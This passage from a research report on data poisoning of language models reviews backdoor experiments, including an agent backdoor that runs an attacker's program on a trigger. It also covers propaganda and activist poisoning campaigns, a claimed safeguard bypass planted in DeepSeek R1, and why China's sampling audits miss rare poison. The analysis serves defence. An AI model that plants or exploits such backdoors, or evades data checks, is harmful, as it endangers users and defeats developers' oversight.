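The biggest gap in the evidence is what happens after pretraining. Souly and colleagues say in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not survive fine-tuning, and they also say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites their study as evidence that such backdoors do survive. In the 2024 experiments, by Souly and colleagues' account, gibberish backdoors had survived fine-tuning, while backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly had not. Further pretraining on clean text also slowly weakened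 their own language-switching backdoor.

### The case for publishing

Anthropic argued that defenders would gain more than attackers from learning that 250 documents might be enough, though announcing it could encourage people to try. An attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Developers are also unlikely to prepare for an attack they think is impossible. Anthropic thought that attackers' main difficulty was getting any text into a corpus at all, so a lower number would not help them much. An attacker who was sure of getting one page in could simply make that page longer. The attacker would still have to make the backdoor survive later training and any defences the developer had added.

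The argument about access is reasonable, since the planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested rarely reached the corpus. The suggestion about longer pages is more doubtful, because the study did not vary the length of its documents, and one long page might not have the same effect as many separate ones.

A developer can inspect the data after an attacker has poisoned it, but moving second is no advantage to a developer who never does. The result was probably still worth publishing, because the attack was already public and the team released neither code nor data. Their work mostly corrected the false reassurance that came from measuring poisoned documents as a percentage of the training data.

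### Backdoors that make an agent act

An AI agent runs commands and uses other software to carry out tasks, so a backdoor in one can do much more damage than a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested whether poisoned web text could plant such a backdoor and whether the backdoor would survive ordinary training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models to be command-line assistants using only clean data, which included worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks that a program could grade. If the backdoor worked, the trigger would make the assistant download and run a program that the attacker controlled.

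They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the finished agents obeyed the trigger, averaged over three training runs. It gives the results for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned text.

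| Model size (parameters) | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: per single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: per single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent meets the same situation many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for a widely used product, but the single-try figure better reflects what one user would experience. Results also varied a lot around the averages. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file path, the three runs ranged from 24% to 84%. Without a trigger, the finished agents almost never ran the attacker's command, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

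In this study the larger models were more vulnerable, roughly the opposite of the trend in Graf and colleagues' test of company preferences. The two studies planted very different things, and neither tested models above 4 billion parameters, so extending either trend to commercial models would be risky.

The agent backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish one. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, it contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the agents never ran the attacker's command. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command in response to the rare string at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. Across all tries, it did so about once in 1,400.

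Counting documents exaggerates the difference somewhat, because these averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' experiment. At that length, 2,500 documents held only slightly more text than the earlier 250. Measured in tokens, the full dose was still about 240 times larger.

The smaller runs don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this kind of backdoor. Three models each got 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare string, in corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The agents obeyed at least once on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, respectively. Success should have risen with model size if only the number mattered and larger models were more vulnerable, but each figure comes from a single run, so the jump in the middle may be luck. This evidence doesn't show how many documents it would take to plant a reliable backdoor in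 a commercial agent, only that 250 would probably not be enough.

The researchers doubt that filters would reliably remove this kind of poison. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which would help no matter how the backdoor got there.

### Why more clean text may not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues measured the near-constant number of poisoned documents but did not explain it. One plausible reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so no amount of clean training text directly counters the poison by showing the trigger with a sensible continuation.

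A theory of ordinary degradation fits this idea. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the share of poison, C is a constant and the exponent a sets how quickly the damage shrinks as that share shrinks. In a well-behaved mathematical model of learning, a would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. They built a simplified, exactly solvable model to explain why the exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

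In the simplified model, the exponent a depends on how much clean data bears on each thing the model has to learn. When that data is plentiful, clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones everywhere, but when it is scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate the one thing it concerns. For one setting of the model, a is 1 with plentiful data and 1/2 with scarce data, so reducing the share of poison to a hundredth reduces the damage to a hundredth in the plentiful case but only to a tenth in the scarce one.

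A trigger that appears in no clean document looks like an extreme case of scarcity. This interpretation goes beyond what Halder and colleagues claim, because they measured no backdoors and worked only with shares, not document counts. But it would explain why even an enormous corpus can offer no protection against a backdoor triggered by one obscure string.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, address the near-constant number of poisoned documents by analysing a tiny classifier. The attacker adds a trigger to a share π of the examples in one category and changes their labels. They calculated how strong, and therefore how visible, the trigger has to be. If the classifier can only weigh features it already has, the required strength grows in proportion to 1/π^(1/2), so with a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the classifier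 can learn new features, as modern networks do, the poison creates a detector for the trigger. The required strength then grows only as 1/π^(1/4), so with the same reduction in poison, the trigger must be about three times as strong. Tests on artificial data and three sets of images agreed with both formulas.

This helps explain why poison can work at shares that were too small under older theory, but not why the number of documents needed would be constant. Under the formula, the trigger must be stronger as the share falls, by a factor of about 2.6 over the 43-fold range of corpus sizes in Souly and colleagues' experiment, yet they used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so the calculation uses only the share of poisoned examples, not their number. The image tests used shares of 1% or more, thousands of times higher than in the largest language model. The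 constant number remains an experimental finding without a full explanation.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In fine-tuning, clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that one model can pick up another's habits from unrelated output if both started as the same model. But when they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A new copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

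The team trained another copy on the poisoned lists alone for just as long, and it still answered in English, so the extra training time was not the cause. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to attach German to the task, which is much the more prominent of the two, and the habit then stays hidden in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name to account for it. The researchers put this into a formula:

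L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the fraction of the habit that appears in a conversation containing the trigger. There are p poisoned examples and n clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to attach the habit to the task and to the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, close to the 72% in the experiment. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and adding more has no effect. L can't rise above 1/(1 + c/p) however much clean data there is, so the attacker still needs a minimum amount of poison. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the minimum was about 500 examples.

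The effect also appeared outside number lists. A small image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits, each marked with a white patch, misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5%. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. The team trained a model on examples of a model gaming its tests under a special instruction. With only these examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful, compared with 15.7% when most of the training set was clean.

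These results don't show that adding clean web pages strengthens poison in pretraining. The language experiments tested only fine-tuning, on two small models, and the clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely to strengthen it. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. When poison made up a very small share of the data, adding clean data weakened its effect, and poison on the web normally makes up a much smaller share than that.

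The finding matters more for fine-tuning datasets that a developer assembles from several suppliers. An auditor who tests one supplier's data alone could find nothing wrong, even though the same data would create a backdoor in the finished mixture. The auditor would need to test the combination that the developer plans to use.

### False medical information

Poison can also do harm without a trigger. Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary of their *Nature Medicine* article by the US health agency AHRQ. The false text made up 0.001% of the training data. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to prompts designed to draw them out rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks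 did not change.

The benchmarks probably didn't detect the poisoning because it affected so little of what they measure. The attack targeted selected medical topics, according to NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. A model can give worse advice on those topics and still do just as well on general language tests.

The share was about six times what the gibberish backdoor needed in the largest model, but the comparison is loose because the two attacks are different. Clean data contains accurate claims that can counteract false ones about a treatment, but nothing that counteracts a rare trigger. The share of poison may therefore matter more for misinformation than for backdoors. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the team used only one training dataset. Carew, a doctor who summarised the study, considers the use of a single dataset a significant limitation.

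Alber and colleagues also built a check that screens the model's answers rather than its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its recall as 91.9%, meaning it caught about eleven in twelve harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines recall with how often the warnings were right, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm.

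A hospital might accept that many false alarms to catch most of the dangerous advice. The method requires that someone has already compiled the correct facts, which is more realistic for drug interactions than for politics or product recommendations. It also would not catch a backdoor that makes an agent run a harmful command, because the command contains no medical claim to check.

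## Poisoning campaigns outside the laboratory

Unlike researchers running an experiment, outsiders almost never know what poison went into a commercial model's training data, so most claims about real campaigns rest on chatbots' answers. Those answers are weak evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot may be repeating a false claim that it found through a web search or that a leading question suggested. Few investigations so far could distinguish these cases from claims the model had learned in training.

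### A propaganda network with almost no readers

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers it. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages and across about 150 domains. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

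Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI systems rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

That is a reasonable inference, but nobody has produced instructions or testimony from the network. The clearest statement of intent that NewsGuard quotes comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a meeting there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network spreads his false stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it. Such boasts are also somewhat unreliable, since Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

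### What chatbots repeat

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its analysts asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as though it were true, and as someone trying to produce disinformation would. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

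The well-known 34% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would have seen false answers. In a third of the tests, the analysts were trying to get a false answer, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard later gave the German broadcaster DW a separate figure for neutral and leading questions, which *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports as wrong answers in about 16% "of all cases". If that means 16% of all 450 answers, the chatbots got about 24% of the neutral and leading questions wrong, and 53% of the hostile ones. If it means 16% of the 300 neutral and leading questions, they got about 69% of the hostile ones wrong. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim but added a warning to be cautious.

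The test provides very little evidence that the chatbots were poisoned through their training data. NewsGuard mentioned both "retrieved data" and the saturation of training data, but its examples suggest retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its findings. That article was too recent to have been in the chatbot's training data.

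Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower numbers in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support the false claim.

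None of the 34 links appeared in answers about the well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable pages are so scarce that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. On this account, a chatbot cites Pravda about imaginary laboratories in Armenia because no newspaper has written about them.

The explanation fits the links well but the false answers less well, because 14 of the 21 false answers came from Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site. Gemini may have guessed, repeated a claim in the question, used pages it didn't cite or learned the claims in training, and the study doesn't show which. The researchers also argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links on all kinds of questions. That is a fair test of a campaign to dominate search results, but it could miss claims learned in training, which a model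 can repeat without citing a page. The study is therefore good evidence that the problem was small in April 2025, but weaker evidence about its cause.

False answers can also disappear once fact-checkers have addressed the claims. In November 2025, a commentator at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed both claims and linked to fact-checks. Two questions are weak evidence, and the chatbots had changed in the meantime, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier errors came from search results.

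### The 2026 measurements

Later tests were larger. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was even lower for questions based on ordinary news. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

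*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined sources rather than false claims. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants to questions about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited outlets that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual.

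These citations did not increase before the election, so the researchers attribute them mainly to how the assistants choose sources in Russian, not to a coordinated campaign. The assistants also cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects, which limits the data-void explanation. A shortage of reliable pages may explain why a chatbot repeats an obscure falsehood, but not why it quotes Russian state media about an election that Latvian newspapers covered widely.

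The British think tank Demos found more false answers with a narrower test, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. Demos was also concerned with retrieval, particularly of false material placed on sites that look trustworthy.

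| Test | Subject | Answers | Repeated false or Kremlin-aligned claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, a third of the prompts hostile | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, some very obscure | 416 | 5% |
| InternetUA, on Demos | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects that mainstream media ignore | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

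The results range from 5% to about 70% largely because the researchers asked about different things. GDI deliberately chose subjects that it had shown lacked reliable coverage, so its figure describes the worst case. Greene and Shapiro come closest to measuring how often someone asking about Ukraine would encounter propaganda. None of the five tests separates what a model learned in training from what it found by searching, which researchers could do by asking the same questions with search switched off.

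### From the web archive into the model

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for evidence of training on pages from the Pravda network, starting with Common Crawl. By November 2025, Common Crawl's archives held about 40,000 English-language pages from the network, up from 37 a year earlier. The network had made its pages easier to crawl by publishing a directory of them.

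Those pages still had to get through developers' filters. At the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for planted comments, about 2,200 of the Pravda pages would reach a corpus. That is many more than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. But unlike a rare trigger, the Pravda stories compete with all the other reporting about Ukraine. Nobody has measured how many pages it would take to shift a large model's account of the war.

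DFRLab then tested whether a model had memorised propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The test used the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which had not been trained to chat. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models memorise Pravda content. The model did reproduce, almost word for word, an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

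Other campaigns left no such trace. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's text. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names, failed because its articles load only in a reader's browser, so Common Crawl's archive contains empty pages. The model did reproduce some press releases that the network had carried in a simpler format.

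DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT article supports this if "compromised" means that a model memorised a false story. But RT is an open broadcaster with millions of readers, and DFRLab doesn't suggest that RT wrote the article for AI systems. The evidence on Pravda shows only that its articles are in the archive. However, a model that fails to reproduce an article may still have learned its claims.

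Some developers have taken precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian-language data by topic and excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to do this. NewsGuard points out that blocking domains has a limited effect because the network keeps adding new ones and the same stories are available from the outlets it copies.

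The strongest evidence that propaganda affects models through training concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with newspaper articles the Chinese government had scripted or with articles from an official study app. It found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

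Commercial models had apparently trained on such text too. When given the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, they correctly supplied the last ten in 3% to almost 10% of cases. Messing, one of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

To test the text's effect, the team continued the pretraining of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. The original model's training data contained little Chinese, and the experiment added a concentrated set of Chinese documents, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a commercial model.

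Waight and colleagues say the mechanism is similar to data poisoning but doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. This isn't poisoning by the usual definition, because Chinese officials wrote the articles to influence people rather than models. The findings still show that a state can get a lot of text into training data and that the text can change a model's answers. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so an auditor who checked the list of websites would have missed most of them.

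### The DeepSeek R1 report

In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator reported having deliberately changed a language model by planting text in public code repositories. By this account, the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and later allowed users to get past the model's safeguards.

Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact and use it to argue that such attacks are already happening. But their source is a post that Pliny wrote with a co-author, so the person who planted the text is also the main witness. The account is plausible because developers train on public code, the attack needed no special access, and laboratory results suggest that a small amount of text can sometimes be enough.

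To confirm the claim, someone would have to show that the text was in the training data and that it changed the model's behavior. DeepSeek released the model but not the data, so outsiders can't check the first point. They could partly check the second by running the model without a search tool and comparing it with similar models trained before the text went online. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because a model may obey a well-written request to drop its safeguards even if it never saw the text in training. For now, the case is the best candidate for a successful attack on a commercial language model, but it rests on the word of one interested party. No harm to users has been reported.

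### Poison as protest

Artists were the first to poison training data in protest on any scale. In January 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, free software that alters a picture in ways that people barely notice. A model that trains on enough altered pictures learns the wrong association, for example that the word "dog" goes with pictures of cats. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could make an image generator of the time draw a single subject wrongly. The team wanted to make it expensive to use pictures without permission, so that companies would pay for licences instead.

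In 2025 another group of academics presented LightShed, a program that recognised almost all the pictures Nightshade had altered and could largely undo the changes. Artists can't then improve the protection on pictures that a company has already copied. There is no public evidence that Nightshade damaged a commercial image generator, although it may have made some developers more careful about what they collected.

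Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, targets language models by supplying website owners with corrupted data for crawlers. According to Landymore, the data includes code with logic errors and other bugs, and the project promises a practically endless supply. Landymore adds that nobody knows how many sites will take part or whether AI companies can easily filter the data out.

The amount of text needed is a serious obstacle. To make up 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token corpus, the activists would need to get 11 billion tokens past the filters, though fewer would be enough if they affected only the model's programming. The closest thing to evidence of success is a single page of junk text that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb, and they did not show that it harmed a model.

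The Reddit group r/poison began in the same month and had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews. Its members post false statements written like ordinary conversation, hoping that AI systems will repeat them. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance bit him, and that Vance had also died, aged 205. For a while, DuckDuckGo users who asked got an AI search summary saying that Trump was dead.

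DuckDuckGo's false answer almost certainly came from retrieval, although AdNews wrote that the company's language model had "absorbed" the story. The answer appeared and disappeared within ten weeks of the supposed death, with no report that the model had been retrained. The harm was the false answer itself, which DuckDuckGo appears to have corrected.

### Whose data, and who gets hurt

Supporters of these projects mainly make an argument about consent. Many people think AI companies had no right to take text and pictures without asking, and authors and artists have sued over it. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but as DFRLab notes, crawlers can ignore the request. Supporters argue that people who alter their own pictures, or put junk on their own pages, affect only the companies that take that material.

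The founders of Poison Fountain argue instead that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that regulation can't stop a technology already available worldwide, so "What's left is weapons". Anyone who accepts this might think it justifies some harm to users. But the argument supports damaging AI systems generally, whether or not anybody took the activists' work.

Critics see poisoning as sabotage that mostly hurts people other than its targets. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls it both a protest and a genuine security concern, with "a huge risk of collateral damage". If corrupted code did make a programming assistant worse, the faults would appear in the software of businesses that use it but never scraped websites. Small developers and makers of open models depend most on public web archives and tend to filter them less thoroughly,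 so they would probably suffer before the large companies the activists are targeting.

The rabies story shows how bystanders can be misled even when nobody is trying to fool them. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group is "clearly satire", and a person who read the whole post would agree. But the search summary included the death without the jokes. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, partly defends the activists by comparing their methods with those of companies that try to get chatbots to mention their brands. The comparison is fair, but it discredits the marketing more than it excuses the false news.

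The consent argument is strongest for Nightshade, because artists alter only their own work and a company can avoid the harm by not copying it. It is weaker for Poison Fountain, whose stated purpose is damage, and weaker still for false news posted on a site that millions of other people use. Someone inspecting a dataset would want to find the poisoned data whatever its author's motives.

### What has happened so far

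| Case | Who did it and why | Evidence that it reached training | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | A company in Crimea; pro-Russian influence, perhaps aimed at AI | Pages in Common Crawl, none traced to a model | Some chatbots cited false stories found by searching |
| Chinese state media | The Chinese government; to influence people | Text in an open dataset, phrases that commercial models complete | Probably more favourable answers about China |
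| DeepSeek R1 | A security researcher; to get past safeguards | The researcher's own account | No reported victims |
| Nightshade | Artists; to deter unlicensed copying | Laboratory tests only | None shown |
| Poison Fountain | Activists; to damage AI models | One page of similar text in a public corpus | None shown |
| r/poison | Reddit users; to mislead AI systems | None | A false search summary, since corrected |

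Lists of real poisoning attacks often include cases that don't clearly qualify. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases as real-world examples. Two are research studies, one on a drug-dosing model and the other on Wikipedia and LAION. The researchers in the second study never edited Wikipedia. The third case is the Pravda network, whose text, Hershkovitz writes, "may later be scraped" into training data. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to misbehave in 2016.

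Tay and the attacks on Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal show that outsiders can corrupt a system that keeps learning from what they send it. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker deliberately poisoned the training data of a commercial language model and harmed its users.

This evidence is more reassuring about some kinds of attack than others. A campaign to make chatbots repeat the Kremlin's view of Ukraine should show up when researchers collect 90,000 answers on the subject, and Greene and Shapiro found little sign that such a campaign had succeeded. The same test would probably miss a backdoor. Outsiders can't search most companies' training data for backdoors, and a company that found one in its own model might not announce it.

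## Inspecting samples and filtering: what a check of the data can find

China already makes AI companies inspect samples of their training data. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and include a safety report. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, gives the instructions for that report in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which the government turned into a national standard in 2025. The inspections suit the problems the drafters had in mind, which are fairly common in web text, but poison can be millions of times rarer.

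### China's sampling rule

Before collecting data from a source, a company must assess a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company can't use that source. After collection, it must repeat the check on the collected data, then inspect the whole corpus. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard in force since 1 November 2025, keeps the original figures but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video.

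| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Not specified | At most 5% banned content |
| Reading by people | 4,000 items of each data type | 96% acceptable |
| Keywords and classifiers | 10% of each data type | 98% acceptable |

The whole-corpus checks cover 31 risks. Eight are kinds of banned content, such as incitement to subvert state power, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to sensitive services such as medicine. Poisoning is not on the list, but some poisoned text would fall into the listed categories. In *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*, Zou (2025) quotes an expert who warned of campaigns to plant material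 contrary to "core socialist values", which the reviewers already look for.

A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), does recommend looking for two kinds of poison. The first is large amounts of mislabelled or irrelevant data meant to make a model worse overall. The second is data with particular features meant to cause errors on particular inputs, which describes many backdoors. But the assessor checks only the system logs for evidence that the company found and removed poison, and a company can ignore this item and still comply.

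The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, at least three responsible people must sign the report, including the company's legal representative. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, the company then gives officials test accounts so they can try the model before its release, sometimes over several rounds of changes. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests. Bit Wise describes no similar outside inspection of the training data, so the company may be the only one to see that data even when an independent tester tries the chatbot.

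*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports on later inspections that the Ministry of Public Security announced on 6 December 2026. More than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, but the ministry didn't say how many it had inspected. A company could pass the sampling checks and still have poor records or careless labelling, so the figure doesn't show that the sampling rule fails.

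### What 4,000 documents can show

A sample of 4,000 is a good size for measuring faults that affect a few percent of a corpus. If 3% of the documents are unacceptable, careful reviewers will find about 120, and the corpus will almost certainly pass. If 5% are unacceptable, they will find about 200, and the corpus will fail more than 99% of the time. At a minute per document, reviewing the sample takes one person about 67 hours. The size of the corpus has practically no effect on the sample size needed, which is why pollsters can use samples of similar size for small and large countries.

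Rare documents are another matter. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents, enough for a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, in a corpus of a billion. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

where k is the number of poisoned documents, N the size of the corpus and n the size of the sample. With a sample of 4,000, the chance is about 0.1%, or one in a thousand. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3N/k, which is 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would keep 100 reviewers busy for a year.

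| Bad documents in a billion | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1% | 12 million |
| 2,500 | 1% | 1.2 million |
| 250,000 | 63% | 12,000 |
| 10 million (1%) | Over 99.9% | 300 |

A clean sample is weak evidence that a corpus contains no poison. If reviewers find nothing wrong in 4,000 documents, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.075%, but a corpus of a billion documents could still contain some 750,000 bad ones at that rate. Banerjee and Aarne warn that sampling becomes less effective as datasets grow. If an attacker needs the same 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus, reviewers must read about 1.2% of it to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, so a corpus ten times larger requires ten times as much reading.

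These figures assume that reviewers recognise poison when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to read twice as much. Some poison would be obvious, such as a page that turns into gibberish halfway through. But a reviewer could read all 5,000 number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to make a model answer in German and find nothing wrong.

The pass marks are also unsuited to poisoning. A corpus passes China's check with up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample of 4,000, because the rule only limits how common bad content is. That makes sense for insults and pirated novels, which do little harm in small amounts. But a single confirmed example of poison should be enough to start an investigation, even if the other 3,999 documents are clean.

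China's machine check has the same weakness, despite its much larger sample. A 10% sample of a billion documents is 100 million, which would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones. But the keywords and classifiers are built to find the 31 listed risks, so they might not flag the poisoned documents. Even if they flagged all 25, the corpus would pass, because the 2% allowance permits two million bad documents in a sample that large.

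Checking each source separately can work better, because poison is often concentrated. If all 250 poisoned pages are on one website with 1,000 pages, a sample of just 20 pages from that site has a 99.7% chance of including at least one. But Common Crawl's August 2026 archive covers 40.2 million hosts, and reading up to 20 pages from each could mean reading 800 million pages. The Chinese standard lets a company count an entire open dataset as one source, which avoids this burden but loses the advantage of checking each site separately. Checking by source would also help less if attackers planted comments across thousands of reputable sites.

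Sampling is much more useful for fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 4,000 will include about ten. China's rule is also stricter for fine-tuning data. Reviewers must sample every batch of examples that people have labelled to teach a model a task, and discard any batch in which they find banned content. Different people must do the labelling and reviewing, which makes it harder for one dishonest worker to get bad examples past review.

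### What a filter costs the attacker and the developer

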